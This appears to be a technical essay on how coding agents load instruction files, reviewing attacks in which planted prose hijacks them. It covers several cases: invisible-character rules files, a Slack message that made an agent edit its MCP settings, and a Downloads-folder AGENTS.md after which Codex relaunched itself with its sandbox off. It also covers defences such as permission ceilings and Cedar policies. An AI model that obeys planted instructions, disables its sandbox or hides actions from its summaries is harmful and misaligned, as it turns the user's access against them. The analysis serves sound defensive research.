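Codex and Claude Code both treat the file as instructions. Bolin writes that in Codex, a message's role indicates how much weight its content should have. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Instruction files have the role `user`, which does not identify who wrote them. A file from a repository the user has just downloaded therefore has the same rank as the user's own request.

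For configuration, the useful distinction is between authors. A harness needs to know who wrote the file and how much that person may authorise.

It can be hard to tell who wrote a configuration file, even in a well-run project. Repositories record who committed each line, but that person may not have written it. Both agents can generate a first version of the file from the code. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues quote one AGENTS.md that tells agents to update it whenever they learn something useful for future tasks. If an agent learns something from a stranger's bug report, the stranger's claim can enter the file, and every later session will load it as the project's own instruction. Memory notes can carry text into later sessions in the same way, and a colleague is even less likely to review it.

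A company may be willing to let any contributor's file choose the folder for new components, but not authorise sending customer data to a new address. Settings files already make such distinctions. Codex lets a repository set some keys but not others, and ordinary code can apply this rule because each setting has a name. The harness can delete `openai_base_url` from a stranger's settings, but it can't reliably find every sentence in AGENTS.md that asks for something similar, because sentences don't have keys.

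Any limit therefore has to apply to the agent's actions. Anthropic recommends that companies put code style and reminders about handling data in CLAUDE.md, and blocked commands in the settings that the harness enforces.

### The case for leaving it in prose

Developers have good reasons to keep writing configuration in prose. One project in the study by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues asks agents to write tests that use the program as a person would, instead of checking its internal details. The designers of a configuration format could not have anticipated that instruction and provided a field for it, and a human programmer would need the same explanation.

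Some of the contents could move out of these files, though. After removing false alarms, dos Santos and colleagues found that 58 of the 100 files repeated rules, such as line length, that a formatting program can enforce. A project that already runs such a program can delete those rules from the file without losing anything. The study didn't measure how much of each file those rules took up, so its results don't show how much prose would remain.

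Another defence of the current arrangement is that an instruction file gives an attacker nothing new, because repositories already contain code that people trust. When developers download a project and run its tests, other people's code runs with their permissions. Anyone who can change AGENTS.md can probably change the test scripts too, and an attack through a script doesn't depend on a model following instructions.

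This is right for a developer who was going to build the project anyway, on the same computer and with the same access. It doesn't cover someone who starts an agent only to ask what an unfamiliar project does. That person may never intend to run the project's scripts, but Codex loads AGENTS.md before doing any work. Reviewers may also read a change to a Markdown file less carefully than a change to a script, because the Markdown looks like documentation.

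An agent can also have access that a build script lacks. A careful developer may run a project's tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no passwords or network connection. Codex sandboxes its own command-line tool, but Bolin notes that the sandbox doesn't cover tools from MCP services, which have to provide their own safeguards. If one of those tools can send email, a sentence in AGENTS.md could lead the agent to send a message, which a sandboxed script could not do.

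## Attacks through instruction files and what tests found, 2025 to 2026

A coding agent receives its instruction file as though the user had written it, so anyone who can add text to that file can try to use the agent's permissions. Researchers demonstrated such attacks in 2025, and in October 2026 a security company reported a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. In the most instructive cases, an agent followed a stranger's text and wrote a conventional settings file, which a parser then accepted as valid.

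### Instructions in invisible characters

In March 2025, Pillar Security published an attack it called the Rules File Backdoor. Its researchers wrote a rules file for Cursor and GitHub Copilot and hid part of the text with Unicode characters that take up no space on the screen, such as marks that change the direction of the text.

A reviewer who opened the file saw a few harmless lines about coding style. The tokeniser also converted the file's invisible characters into tokens, so the model received instructions to add a malicious script to the web pages it wrote and not to mention it. The reviewer and the model therefore got different text from the same file, much as two parsers can read one certificate differently.

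Both vendors at first told Pillar that users were responsible for checking such files. Few users could do that by eye, but a program can easily search for invisible characters, and in May 2025 GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain them. The warning doesn't help with harmful instructions written in ordinary letters.

### A chat message that became a settings file

In August 2025, researchers at Aim Security published CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135), a vulnerability in Cursor. In their example, a user had connected Cursor to Slack and asked the agent to summarise recent messages. One message, from a stranger, contained an instruction to add an entry to `mcp.json`, the file that lists Cursor's MCP services and the command that starts each one. The agent wrote the entry, Cursor started the new service, and the stranger's command ran with the user's permissions.

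The resulting file was valid JSON, and the command was a string in a field meant for commands, like the one in `after_deploy`. The stranger had no access to the file but the agent did, which made the agent a confused deputy.

According to the public vulnerability record, Cursor required approval before an agent edited an existing file of this kind, but not before it created a new one. Cursor fixed this in an update.

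### Comments that a web page doesn't show

Skills are Markdown files, which can contain HTML comments. These comments are hidden when the file is displayed as a formatted page, so a reviewer who reads it that way will miss them, but a harness that loads the raw text will pass them to the model.

Wang, Ma and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air (*When Skills Lie*, 2026). They asked each model to format code using a skill. One version of the skill had an extra comment with instructions to list the computer's environment variables (settings that often include passwords), read credential files and send data to an outside address. Both models proposed at least one of these actions when the comment was there, and neither did without it.

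The researchers then added a short warning to treat skills as untrusted and report hidden instructions. Both models stopped proposing the actions and reported the comment. This was a very small test, with one task, a yes-or-no result for each model, and tool calls that nobody carried out. A general warning to distrust skills also conflicts with the purpose of skills.

Deleting the comments before the model reads the file is a more reliable fix, because it works whatever the comments contain. Claude Code does this with some comments in CLAUDE.md.

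### A changed CLAUDE.md that Claude Code refused

In late February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw attacked six open-source projects in about 37 hours of activity. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) describes it as an autonomous or semi-autonomous AI agent. It submitted 14 pull requests (proposed code changes) and used them to exploit the projects' automated checks. It ran its own code in three of the projects. One was the security scanner Trivy, where it took over the repository and deleted 97 releases. It also published a VS Code extension that started five AI coding assistants in permissive modes and used them to collect passwords from developers' computers.

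The account tried to attack a project called ambient-code/platform with a changed CLAUDE.md. Claude Code identified the text as prompt injection and refused to follow it, which Cohen calls the campaign's only defensive success.

The refusal shows that a model can reject an instruction file even when the harness presents it as legitimate. But one refusal of one text is little evidence of how often that happens. The refusal also depended on the model's judgement, so the model might have followed a calmer or better-disguised file.

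### A worm that mostly used settings files

The Miasma worm, which spread through GitHub on 3 June 2026, also targeted coding agents, but it relied mainly on files that conventional parsers read. A worm is a program that copies itself from one system to the next. This one stole passwords and access tokens, then used the stolen tokens to add itself to every repository they could reach. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a commit that claimed to update a project's dependencies. It actually added the malicious program and five ways to start it:

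| Tool | Kind of file | What starts the program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | JSON settings | A hook, when a session begins |
| Gemini CLI (Google's agent) | JSON settings | A hook, when a session begins |
| VS Code | JSON task file | Opening the folder |
| npm | `package.json` | Running the project's tests |
| Cursor | Prose rule | The model follows an instruction to run it |

Only the Cursor rule relied on a model following instructions. The other four files were valid JSON with a command in a field that accepts commands, so no schema for those tools would have rejected them. The worm's author had little reason to write instructions for a model where a hook was available.

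SafeDep writes that opening an infected folder in VS Code or Claude Code would run the program with no further interaction. On a first visit, VS Code asks whether the user trusts the folder's authors, so the claim is too strong for that editor at least. It is more accurate for a developer who trusted the project months earlier and then downloaded its latest changes. One infected repository belonged to Microsoft's Azure service, where the attacker used a token stolen from a real contributor.

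The worm reached five repositories belonging to one maintainer in 49 seconds. Cleanup took much longer, and SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that 123 repositories belonging to 56 accounts still contained the malicious files on 11 June.

Google Cloud describes a related case involving a malicious task file in what looked like a coding challenge. Opening the folder in an editor led to the download of an untrusted program. Security engineers did not detect the file for several days. Google linked it to a known group of attackers.

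### An AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, is the most detailed account of a real attack through a prose instruction file. Forever Security sells software that monitors AI agents. On one customer's computer, that software stopped a coding agent from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package.

The company's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traced the attempt to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The file was about 13 KB (roughly 2,000 words) and looked like routine engineering guidelines. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, adds that the harmful section came near the end. Nobody knew how the file had got there. The package never ran on the customer's computer, so the only direct evidence of what it would have done comes from later tests.

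Weizman and Samet ran the same file in an isolated virtual machine. When they opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it took these steps:

1. It loaded the AGENTS.md as instructions.
2. It added an MCP service to its own settings file, with a start command that installed the package.
3. Its sandbox blocked the network connection that the installation needed.
4. It started a second copy of Codex with approvals and the sandbox switched off.

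The accounts differ on the last step. David writes that the planted file contained the instruction for that step. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, quotes the researchers as calling the option "a flag the model wrote itself". Both accounts could be true if the file described the option and the model typed it.

Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90 percent of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). The length and dull tone of the file probably mattered, since Codex refused a short request to install a package.

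The researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, so this was a laboratory test, not an observed attack. The file presented a settings change as a connection to a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's model requests and the user's login token to a server the researchers controlled. They then used a captured token to access Anthropic's service as that user. Claude Code made the change in about half the tests. According to Cornelißen, the researchers also got code to run in the same session about a fifth of the time.

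### What nobody has established about the case

The researchers' main theory is that a website put the file in the folder. A web page can start a download by itself and choose the file's name and contents, and their demonstration page did this. The news site BleepingComputer tried the page and received an AGENTS.md file with harmless text. David reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved it without asking but showed a notice, while Brave asked first. The method works, though less silently than Forever Security suggests. There is no evidence that anyone used it against the customer. Another program on the computer, or a person, could have put the file there.

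The choice of package is also odd. The installation command used `launchctl`, a tool that exists only on Macs, but according to David the campaign behind `function-color` delivers malware for Windows. If the customer had a Mac, the package might have done little harm. The attacker may have been testing the method or made a mistake.

Forever Security gives two different estimates of exposure. In its executive summary, it says that half of companies have employees who run these assistants. In its technical summary, it says that about half of its customers run an agent inside the Downloads folder, which is a much stronger claim. A customer is presumably a whole company, so one employee doing this once might be enough for the company to be counted. Forever Security also benefits from a high estimate because it sells protection against this attack.

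The success rates come from the same company, and the press repeats them without testing them independently. There is better evidence for the mechanism, since both vendors document that their agents load instruction files and act on them.

### How a stranger's prose became the user's settings

Codex keeps the user's general settings in a format called TOML, which a strict parser reads. A harmless entry for an MCP service could look like this:

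```
[mcp_servers.haiku]
command = "write-haiku"
```

The entry that Codex wrote in the tests had the same form, with a different command. When Codex next started, its parser accepted the entry because the syntax was correct, the kind of entry was known and the value was a string, as required. Codex then ran the command. These settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session also ran it, whatever project the user opened. Deleting the AGENTS.md file would not have removed the entry.

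The parser worked as designed, but a separate check on who wrote the settings failed. Codex restricts the settings in a repository but applies the settings file in the user's own folder without those restrictions. That is sensible as long as only the user, or a program acting on the user's wishes, can write to that folder. In this case the agent could also write there, and it was acting on a stranger's text.

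The Claude Code test changed the address for model requests, and Claude Code accepted the change from the settings file in the current folder. OpenAI's Codex doesn't let a repository set that address. A similar rule in Claude Code would have made this change useless, although an attacker could then have tried to get the agent to write to the user's general settings.

CurXecute had taken the same path 14 months earlier, from a chat message to a valid list of services. In both cases the model had to follow the prose instructions only once. After that, the command ran as reliably as one the user had configured.

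### The same poisoned project, with different requests

An attack's success also depends on what the user asks for. In *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues measured this with poisoned copies of 20 real projects. They hid a secret on the computer and added code that would send it to an outside server they ran. An attack succeeded if the server received the secret.

The poisoned files were build and test files, not an AGENTS.md. The results are therefore relevant to the argument that an attacker who can change a project's instruction file could do just as much by changing its scripts.

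The researchers varied the task, the wording of the request and the extra instructions that came with it across 1,920 runs. The main tests used Codex with GPT-5.4, and the agent could act without asking for approval.

| Request | Location of the malicious code | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | Build file | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% |
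| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% |

Attacks succeeded more than five times as often when the user asked for a test run as when they asked for a bug fix, although the malicious code was in test files in both cases. (The paper's abstract gives a 4.5-fold difference, which doesn't match these figures.) An agent fixing a bug may never run the poisoned test. Agents that have to run the tests also seem to examine them less. After reading the poisoned file, they warned the user in 11 percent of the test runs, compared with 36 percent of the installations.

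The argument about scripts is partly right, because an attacker who can edit the tests succeeds in almost half of these runs without writing any prose. But an instruction file can change which row of the table applies to the user. Most of these files include instructions for testing, and an agent that follows them may run the poisoned tests when the user asks it to fix a bug.

The wording of the request mattered much less. Very short, vague requests lowered the attack success rate from 24.2 to 19.4 percent. Zhu and colleagues first say this is because the agent explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the poison, but later say it does less work and stops before running it. The later explanation fits their numbers better, because the agent read the poisoned files about as often as before and did not warn the user more often. The effect may also be smaller than it looks, because the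 researchers tried 15 styles of wording on part of the same benchmark and kept the three with the most distinctive results.

In a third of the runs, the agent also had written security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. These made it warn users more often but did not reliably reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. The test of hidden comments in skills was more encouraging, since a written warning stopped both models, but it had a single result for each model, compared with 640 runs with the rules here.

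### The same injected text in different places

In *Where You Inject Matters* (October 2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues put the same injected text in different places. For coding, they combined existing benchmark problems into ten longer tasks so that the agent would read many kinds of file. They counted an attack only if the agent had read the injected text, and they used a script to check whether the attacker's goal had been achieved.

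The table gives success rates for GPT-5.4 and four of the seven goals they tried:

| Place | List all files | Write code open to SQL injection | Copy the system's account file | Delete that file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 67% |
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO list | 61% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 0% |
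| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 0% |

A README introduces a project to human readers. On average across all seven goals, text in the README or TODO list worked 2.6 times as often as the same text in code or data. Each task began with advice to skim the project's documentation, which may have widened this gap a little.

The model has evidently learned that some places are more likely than others to contain instructions it should follow. This is useful when a README explains how to build the project, but an attacker can exploit it by hiding instructions in the same file. *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported a test in which hidden README instructions led agents to send out private data in up to 85 percent of cases.

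Guo and colleagues did not test AGENTS.md. Codex delivers that file as a user message, so an attack placed in it would probably have worked almost as well as one in the user's own request. The figures for tool descriptions support this, since tool descriptions also reach the model as part of its instructions.

Newer models did far better. Across all the files in the coding tests, the attack succeeded 12.2 percent of the time against GPT-5.4, 0.6 percent against GPT-5.6, and never against Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but it succeeded 67 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The injected text in these tests was a short, fixed template, however. In a separate test with office and travel tools, the researchers trained a small model to write injections, using the older GPT-4o as its target. The small model's injections also worked against GPT-5.4 in a third of 30 cases, while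 three standard templates never did.

That helps reconcile these low rates with Forever Security's 90 percent for Codex. A near-zero score for a short template in a README gives little assurance about a 13 KB document that is written to look like ordinary guidelines and placed in a file the harness presents as instructions.

### Whether there is anything to patch

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is doing what its makers intended. It compares this with a browser that displays a phishing page, a fake site that collects passwords. The comparison gives the argument weak support, since browser makers did respond to phishing. They didn't change how browsers display pages, but major browsers now check addresses against lists of known phishing sites first and warn the user.

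According to Markovic, Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, but the Downloads folder qualifies once the user has worked there. That trust also covers files that arrive later. This is tolerable for a project folder, where new files normally come from the user or colleagues. But the Downloads folder receives files from any website the user visits, so the user's earlier decision to trust the folder is no evidence that a new file is safe.

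OpenAI could exclude the Downloads folder from lasting trust, or ask again whenever an instruction file is new or has changed. Anthropic would also need to consider the subfolders of Downloads. Cornelißen points out that Claude Code also collects instruction files from parent folders, so a file planted in Downloads can affect a project the user has unpacked in a subfolder.

Before treating a text file as instructions, a harness could also check it for a label of origin, such as the Mark of the Web on Windows or a similar label on macOS. Office does this before it runs a macro. The operating systems use these labels to stop unfamiliar programs. Markovic notes that this protection doesn't extend to plain text, but a text file can still have the label. The check would disrupt ordinary projects little, because Git, which most developers use to copy repositories, doesn't attach such labels.

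For the same reason, the check would not have helped against Miasma, whose files arrived through Git. It would also miss a file that another program had written to the folder, which remains possible in the customer's case. A trusted origin doesn't guarantee safe contents either. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered version of the Claude Code extension under Anthropic's verified account for about 11 hours.

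Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly responded to the Downloads research by 2 November, according to the same article. OpenAI had responded to an earlier attack demonstrated by NVIDIA, in which a malicious code library wrote an AGENTS.md file for Codex. Its instructions made the agent add a five-minute delay to programs and omit the delay from its summaries. According to daily.dev, OpenAI concluded that the risk was not much greater than that of any compromised library.

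That was a fair answer to NVIDIA, because a library that can write an AGENTS.md is already running code on the computer. It doesn't settle the Downloads case, where a website saves a text file without running anything outside the browser, and the agent then runs code based on that text.

For now, the simplest precaution is to start agents only in the folder of a known project, which blocks this route completely if people remember to do it. Asking users to approve each new instruction file would remove the need to remember, but it would only work if they read the file. In the file on the customer's computer, a user would have had to read about 2,000 words of plausible engineering advice to find the one section that mattered.

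## Permissions and policies that ordinary code enforces, 2025 to 2026

A harness can let the agent read a whole instruction file and then check each tool call the agent makes, instead of trying to find the harmful sentences in the file. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends checking tool calls because a language model can affect the outside world only through the software that carries them out.

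Many agents' tools lack even simple checks. In τ²-Bench, a widely used benchmark, an airline's agent has a written rule against cancelling flights that the passenger has already flown. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, observed that the agent could cancel such a flight anyway, because the rule was in the prompt and the cancellation tool didn't check it. When rules like this were only in the prompt, 52 percent of runs with GPT-4o and 20 percent with the newer GPT-5 broke at least one. A date comparison in the cancellation tool would prevent this mistake with any model.

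A check's reliability also depends on where its inputs come from. In one of AWS's examples, a shop's agent may give a bulk discount only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from their login token, which the model can't change, but the number of items comes from the model's own tool call. A prompt injection could make the model enter 50 for an order of five, so the shop also has to make sure the customer pays for 50.

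### Permissions fixed before the agent reads the files

CapScope, which Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) describe in *Authority Is Not a String*, applies such checks to coding agents that share out their work. When a developer asks for a bug fix, an orchestrating agent gives one sub-agent the job of running the tests and another the job of editing the code. CapScope works in five steps:

1. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders. It proposes the permissions that the whole task will need.
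2. Ordinary code validates the proposal, turns it into a ceiling for the task and freezes it.
3. The orchestrating agent starts work and reads the project's files, including any hostile text in them.
4. When it delegates a step, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. Ordinary code grants only those that fit under the ceiling.
5. Before every tool call, the harness checks the permissions of the agent that made the call. If none of them covers the call, the harness blocks it and informs the model.

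CaMeL also uses capabilities, but its privileged model has to write the whole program before any model reads the data. CapScope's agents can change their plans as they read, as long as they stay within their permissions.

Separate permissions matter because a dangerous action can be a normal part of the task. Suppose several agents are fixing a bug, and the test output contains a fake notice with an instruction to add a new signing key to one of the source files. The agent that runs the tests reads the notice and tries to make the change. A single policy for the whole task would have to allow this, since fixing the bug also requires editing source files. Under CapScope, only the agent that edits the code has permission to change those files, so the harness blocks the change.

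### When one permission is narrower than another

Bouras and colleagues define a capability as a pair (*e*, φ). The effect *e* is read, write or execute, and φ is a true-or-false test of a tool call's arguments. The capability covers a call if the tool has the effect *e* and the call's arguments pass the test. For example, a capability could pair the effect "write" with a test of whether the file is inside the folder `src`.

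A capability (*e*′, φ′) is no broader than (*e*, φ) if the effects are the same and every call that passes φ′ also passes φ:

```
e′ = e   and   φ′(a) implies φ(a) for all arguments a
```

If *D* is the ceiling and *R* is the set of capabilities requested for a sub-agent, the sub-agent receives

```
{ c′ in R : c′ is no broader than some c in D }
```

If the permission ceiling allows writing anywhere in `src`, the orchestrating agent can let a sub-agent write to `src/parser.py`. The harness drops any request for permission to write to the whole project.

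No program could make this comparison for every pair of tests if a test could be any piece of code, so CapScope permits only two kinds. One checks that a file's path starts with a given folder, and the other checks that a command starts with one of a list of allowed prefixes. The harness can compare two such tests by comparing text.

CapScope parses a compound command into its parts and checks each one, so permission to run the testing tool `pytest` doesn't extend to a second command joined to it with `&&`. The shell then parses the command again. If the two parsers split it differently, an attacker could get a forbidden part past the check.

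### 3 successful attacks in 75 runs

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They put an injection in one of five places: the README, AGENTS.md, a skill, a code comment or the test output. The injection was an instruction to do something that the repair didn't need but that could be legitimate in other maintenance work, such as running one of the project's own utilities. They ran each combination of project and location three times under each of four kinds of permission, for a total of 300 runs, all with Qwen3.5-Flash.

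| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions hardly helped, because it covered well-known dangers such as password files, while the attacks were requests for ordinary project work. Under CapScope, the model still tried to carry out the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs. The improvement therefore came mostly from the harness, which blocked the attempts in all but three of those runs.

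Seven repairs failed under CapScope. In two of them, the first model call had left out the permission to edit the code. In two others, the agent running the tests worked out the correct fix but couldn't apply it, and the fix never reached the agent that could. In the other three, the projects passed their tests, but the agents ran past the time limit.

CapScope took more than twice as long as an unrestricted agent, partly because blocked agents kept trying. A person could have stopped them, but the researchers had turned off user approval to keep the runs comparable.

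All three successful attacks came from the 15 runs with the injection in AGENTS.md. The orchestrating agent, which writes the subtasks and requests permissions for them, loads that file automatically. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways for an attack to get through. A sub-agent may have a broader permission than it needs, such as access to a whole folder instead of one file. Or the injected text may change the subtask so that the attacker's action appears to be part of the job and the sub-agent receives permission for it. In both cases the action has to be within the ceiling. No attacks succeeded through the other four places, but each had only 15 runs. At any one of them, a true success rate of 18 percent would still have had about a one in twenty chance of producing no successes.

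### What a permitted action can still do

CapScope doesn't stop an agent from misusing its permissions. An injected comment in a source file can lead the code-editing agent to put a backdoor in any file it is allowed to change.

An allowed command can also run other people's code. `pytest` loads the project's own files, so a poisoned test like those of Zhu and colleagues runs with all the access that `pytest` has. CapScope would allow that command, and only a sandbox could limit the damage. CapScope also always allows search commands such as `grep`, which can read files outside the permitted folders, so it can't stop the agent from reading secrets.

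File names are also untrusted input, because anyone who can add a file to the project can choose its name. The first model call reads these names before any permissions exist. On Linux a name can be 255 bytes, long enough for a sentence or two of instructions. Bouras and colleagues left this attack out of their tests. A user could guard against it by reviewing the ceiling before work starts, since that list of folders and commands is much shorter than the files the agent will read.

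### Rules in English, enforced in Cedar

CapScope's permissions last for one task, but a company also needs permanent rules. The people who know what those rules should be often can't write them in a formal language. In March 2026, AWS released a service that translates English rules into Cedar, a formal language, and checks agents' tool calls against them, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

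A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. "Deploy to the eu-west region", from the prose deployment file, could become:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Deploy", resource)
when { context.input.region == "eu-west" };
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so this rule is enough to block a deployment to `us-east`. If one rule permits a request and another forbids it, Cedar denies it. The language has no loops, so software can analyse a policy for all possible requests at once.

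AWS's service checks each translation in two stages. It first generates a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools and rejects any rule that refers to a nonexistent tool or field. It then looks for logical mistakes, such as rules that allow everything or nothing. In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule requires a customer to be both gold and platinum because its author wrote "and" instead of "or".

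The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. Suppose a shop excludes limited editions from its bulk discount, and someone changes the exclusion to apply only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited editions now gets the discount, so the software reports that the new version is more permissive, even though its extra condition makes it look stricter.

These checks don't compare the rule with what the company intended. If the translation had put `us-east` in the deployment rule, the rule would still have passed both stages.

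### How often translations are wrong

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) lists three typical errors: models invent people or resources, leave out conditions, and write valid rules that mean the wrong thing. The error rate depends heavily on the model. In a test on help desk requests in *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026), the weakest model translated 24.2 percent correctly and the strongest 96.9 percent.

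*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) puts a typed intermediate representation between an English sentence and the policy derived from it. A model fills in a template that records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. Constrained decoding keeps the output within the template, and ordinary code builds the policy from it. The system then turns each rule back into an English sentence, and a separate model call checks whether the original sentence states the same rule. A person reviews any mismatch.

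The researchers tested this on 714 sentences from the requirements for systems such as a hospital's patient records. Every output fitted the template, and 95.7 percent were faithful to the original sentence. The researchers judged faithfulness themselves, without knowing which system had produced each output. The back-translation check flagged about a tenth of the sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. A reviewer who corrected every flagged error would have left five faulty sentences, or 0.7 percent of the total.

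Checking only a policy's structure would have missed most mistakes. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers planted errors that gave users too much access, such as access to a patient's whole record instead of just an identification number. Structural tests found only 9.2 percent of these errors.

A correct translation can still grant too much access if the software that enforces it can't check a condition. A rule may let students register only until registration closes, but the policy engine in this study couldn't check such conditions. Exporting the rules without their conditions made 98 of 715 permissions (13.7 percent) too broad. Habib and colleagues recommend leaving these permissions out, so that the engine denies the requests until another program checks the condition.

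In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a model turns each sentence of the source text into a small Cedar condition, and a reviewer approves the sentence's meaning before the model writes the policy. Ordinary code uses the approved conditions to calculate which requests the final policy must allow and, where the text is complete enough, which it must deny. When a draft fails, Cedar's analysis software often gives the model a specific request that the draft handles wrongly, and the model tries again.

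AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the known correct one in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three AutoCedar runs didn't finish. The other 19 policies satisfied the approved conditions, but those conditions were wrong. In 17 of the 19 cases, the conditions required access that the correct policy denied.

The reviewer is therefore hard to replace. For the sentence "Band members may download any track", a model could write a condition that the user has the role "band member". This looks right, but it lets in the members of every other band on the website, and no later check can find the mistake. AutoCedar's reviewer can be a person or another model, but Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested it with people.

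A translation can also be too strict. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an 88-rule policy for a hospital's agent into Cedar and applied the translation to recordings of earlier runs. On ordinary tasks, it would have blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence of thorough enforcement, but they didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. Two of the rules that blocked the most calls required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before making a change. A hospital may well want both rules, but unless its agent followed them, staff would soon turn the policy off.

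### The deployment file, sentence by sentence

The prose deployment file has three original sentences and the later one about the haiku. This is one way to divide them between enforcement and advice:

| Sentence | What code can enforce | What remains advice |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy to the eu-west region. | `region` must be `eu-west` | Nothing |
| If a deployment fails, retry it up to three times. | One deployment call per session, with `retries` no higher than 3 | Nothing, if the deployment program does the retrying |
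| Keep the logs short. | `verbose` must be `false` | What to leave out of the logs |
| After a successful deployment, write a haiku about it in the release notes. | After a successful deployment, the agent may add up to 200 characters to the release notes | That the text is a haiku about the deployment |

The sentence about the region is the easiest to convert, but it could name either the usual region or the only permitted one. The difference matters when a user asks for a single deployment to `us-east`. The Cedar rule permits only the named region. AutoCedar prompts its reviewer for clarification when the text doesn't state whether its list of permitted cases is complete.

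A limit on the `retries` field doesn't cap the total number of attempts, because an agent can call the deployment program more than once. With three retries, one call makes up to four attempts and two calls make up to eight. The harness therefore has to count calls, but Cedar decides each request without any memory of earlier ones. AWS now offers a language called Dogwood for this. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that count earlier events in a session or require one to have happened within a certain time. The customer's software chooses the session ID, and an agent that could choose its own could restart the count at any time. The reviewer also has to settle whether "three times" includes the first attempt.

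For the logs, "short" has no exact meaning, so the owner has to replace it with something code can measure. Hong and colleagues give a similar example from the airline benchmark, where an agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. They suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule, but a customer who asks for their money back won't get compensation until they reply with that exact word.

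When an agent is told to write a haiku about a deployment, code can check that the deployment succeeded, that the text goes into the right file and that it is short. It could also count the lines. It can't check that the poem is about the deployment, and a policy that only approves or denies tool calls can't make the agent write one. *SIGIL* (2026) offers a way around the second problem by turning a prose skill into a program of typed instructions, including `DELEGATE`, which hands a limited subtask to an agent. Such a program could run the deployment itself and then call a model to write the poem.

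The 200 characters are still free text, so an intruder who controls the agent can use them to put a lie in the release notes, or an instruction for the next agent that reads the notes. The intruder can't use them to deploy to another continent.

### Rules that need judgement

Hong and colleagues examined the written rules for the airline agent, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records. After removing sentences that weren't rules for the agent, they judged that code could enforce 93 of the remaining 126, or 74 percent. All but five of the 93 needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool's arguments or asking the user to confirm. The rules that code couldn't enforce concerned the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense.

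Each of these agents has a narrow job and a few tools. The researchers also looked at 55 safety benchmarks for general-purpose agents, among which they count coding agents, and found none that contained general rules precise enough to verify. The 74 percent figure therefore probably doesn't apply to a typical AGENTS.md.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tries to enforce instruction files for coding agents. Models turned the AGENTS.md files of 12 Python projects into 788 checks, which a developer can read and edit before use. Some checks block forbidden commands, and others look for forbidden patterns in the code. For 93 of the 788 checks, a model must judge whether the agent broke the rule, because the answer depends on what the code is meant to do. These checks only produce warnings.

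A person examined a sample of 384 violations reported by ContextCov's checks and found about 83 percent to be genuine. Some false alarms are deliberate, because ContextCov responds to an instruction such as "Use pnpm" by blocking three rival package managers everywhere, even if the author meant only one folder. In 300 bug-fixing tasks, agents using ContextCov finished without a detected violation 88.3 percent of the time, compared with 67.0 percent for agents that only read the file. ContextCov's own checks produced both figures, which gives it an advantage, but its agents also fixed slightly more bugs, 172 compared with 159.

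Sharma designed ContextCov for agents that make honest mistakes and assumes that the project's maintainers wrote the file. ContextCov intercepts each command by putting a wrapper with the same name where the shell looks first, so an agent that types a program's full path avoids the check. It wouldn't help much in the Downloads case, where the attacker wrote the rules. CapScope is safer there because it sets its ceiling without reading AGENTS.md.

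### Typed messages between agents

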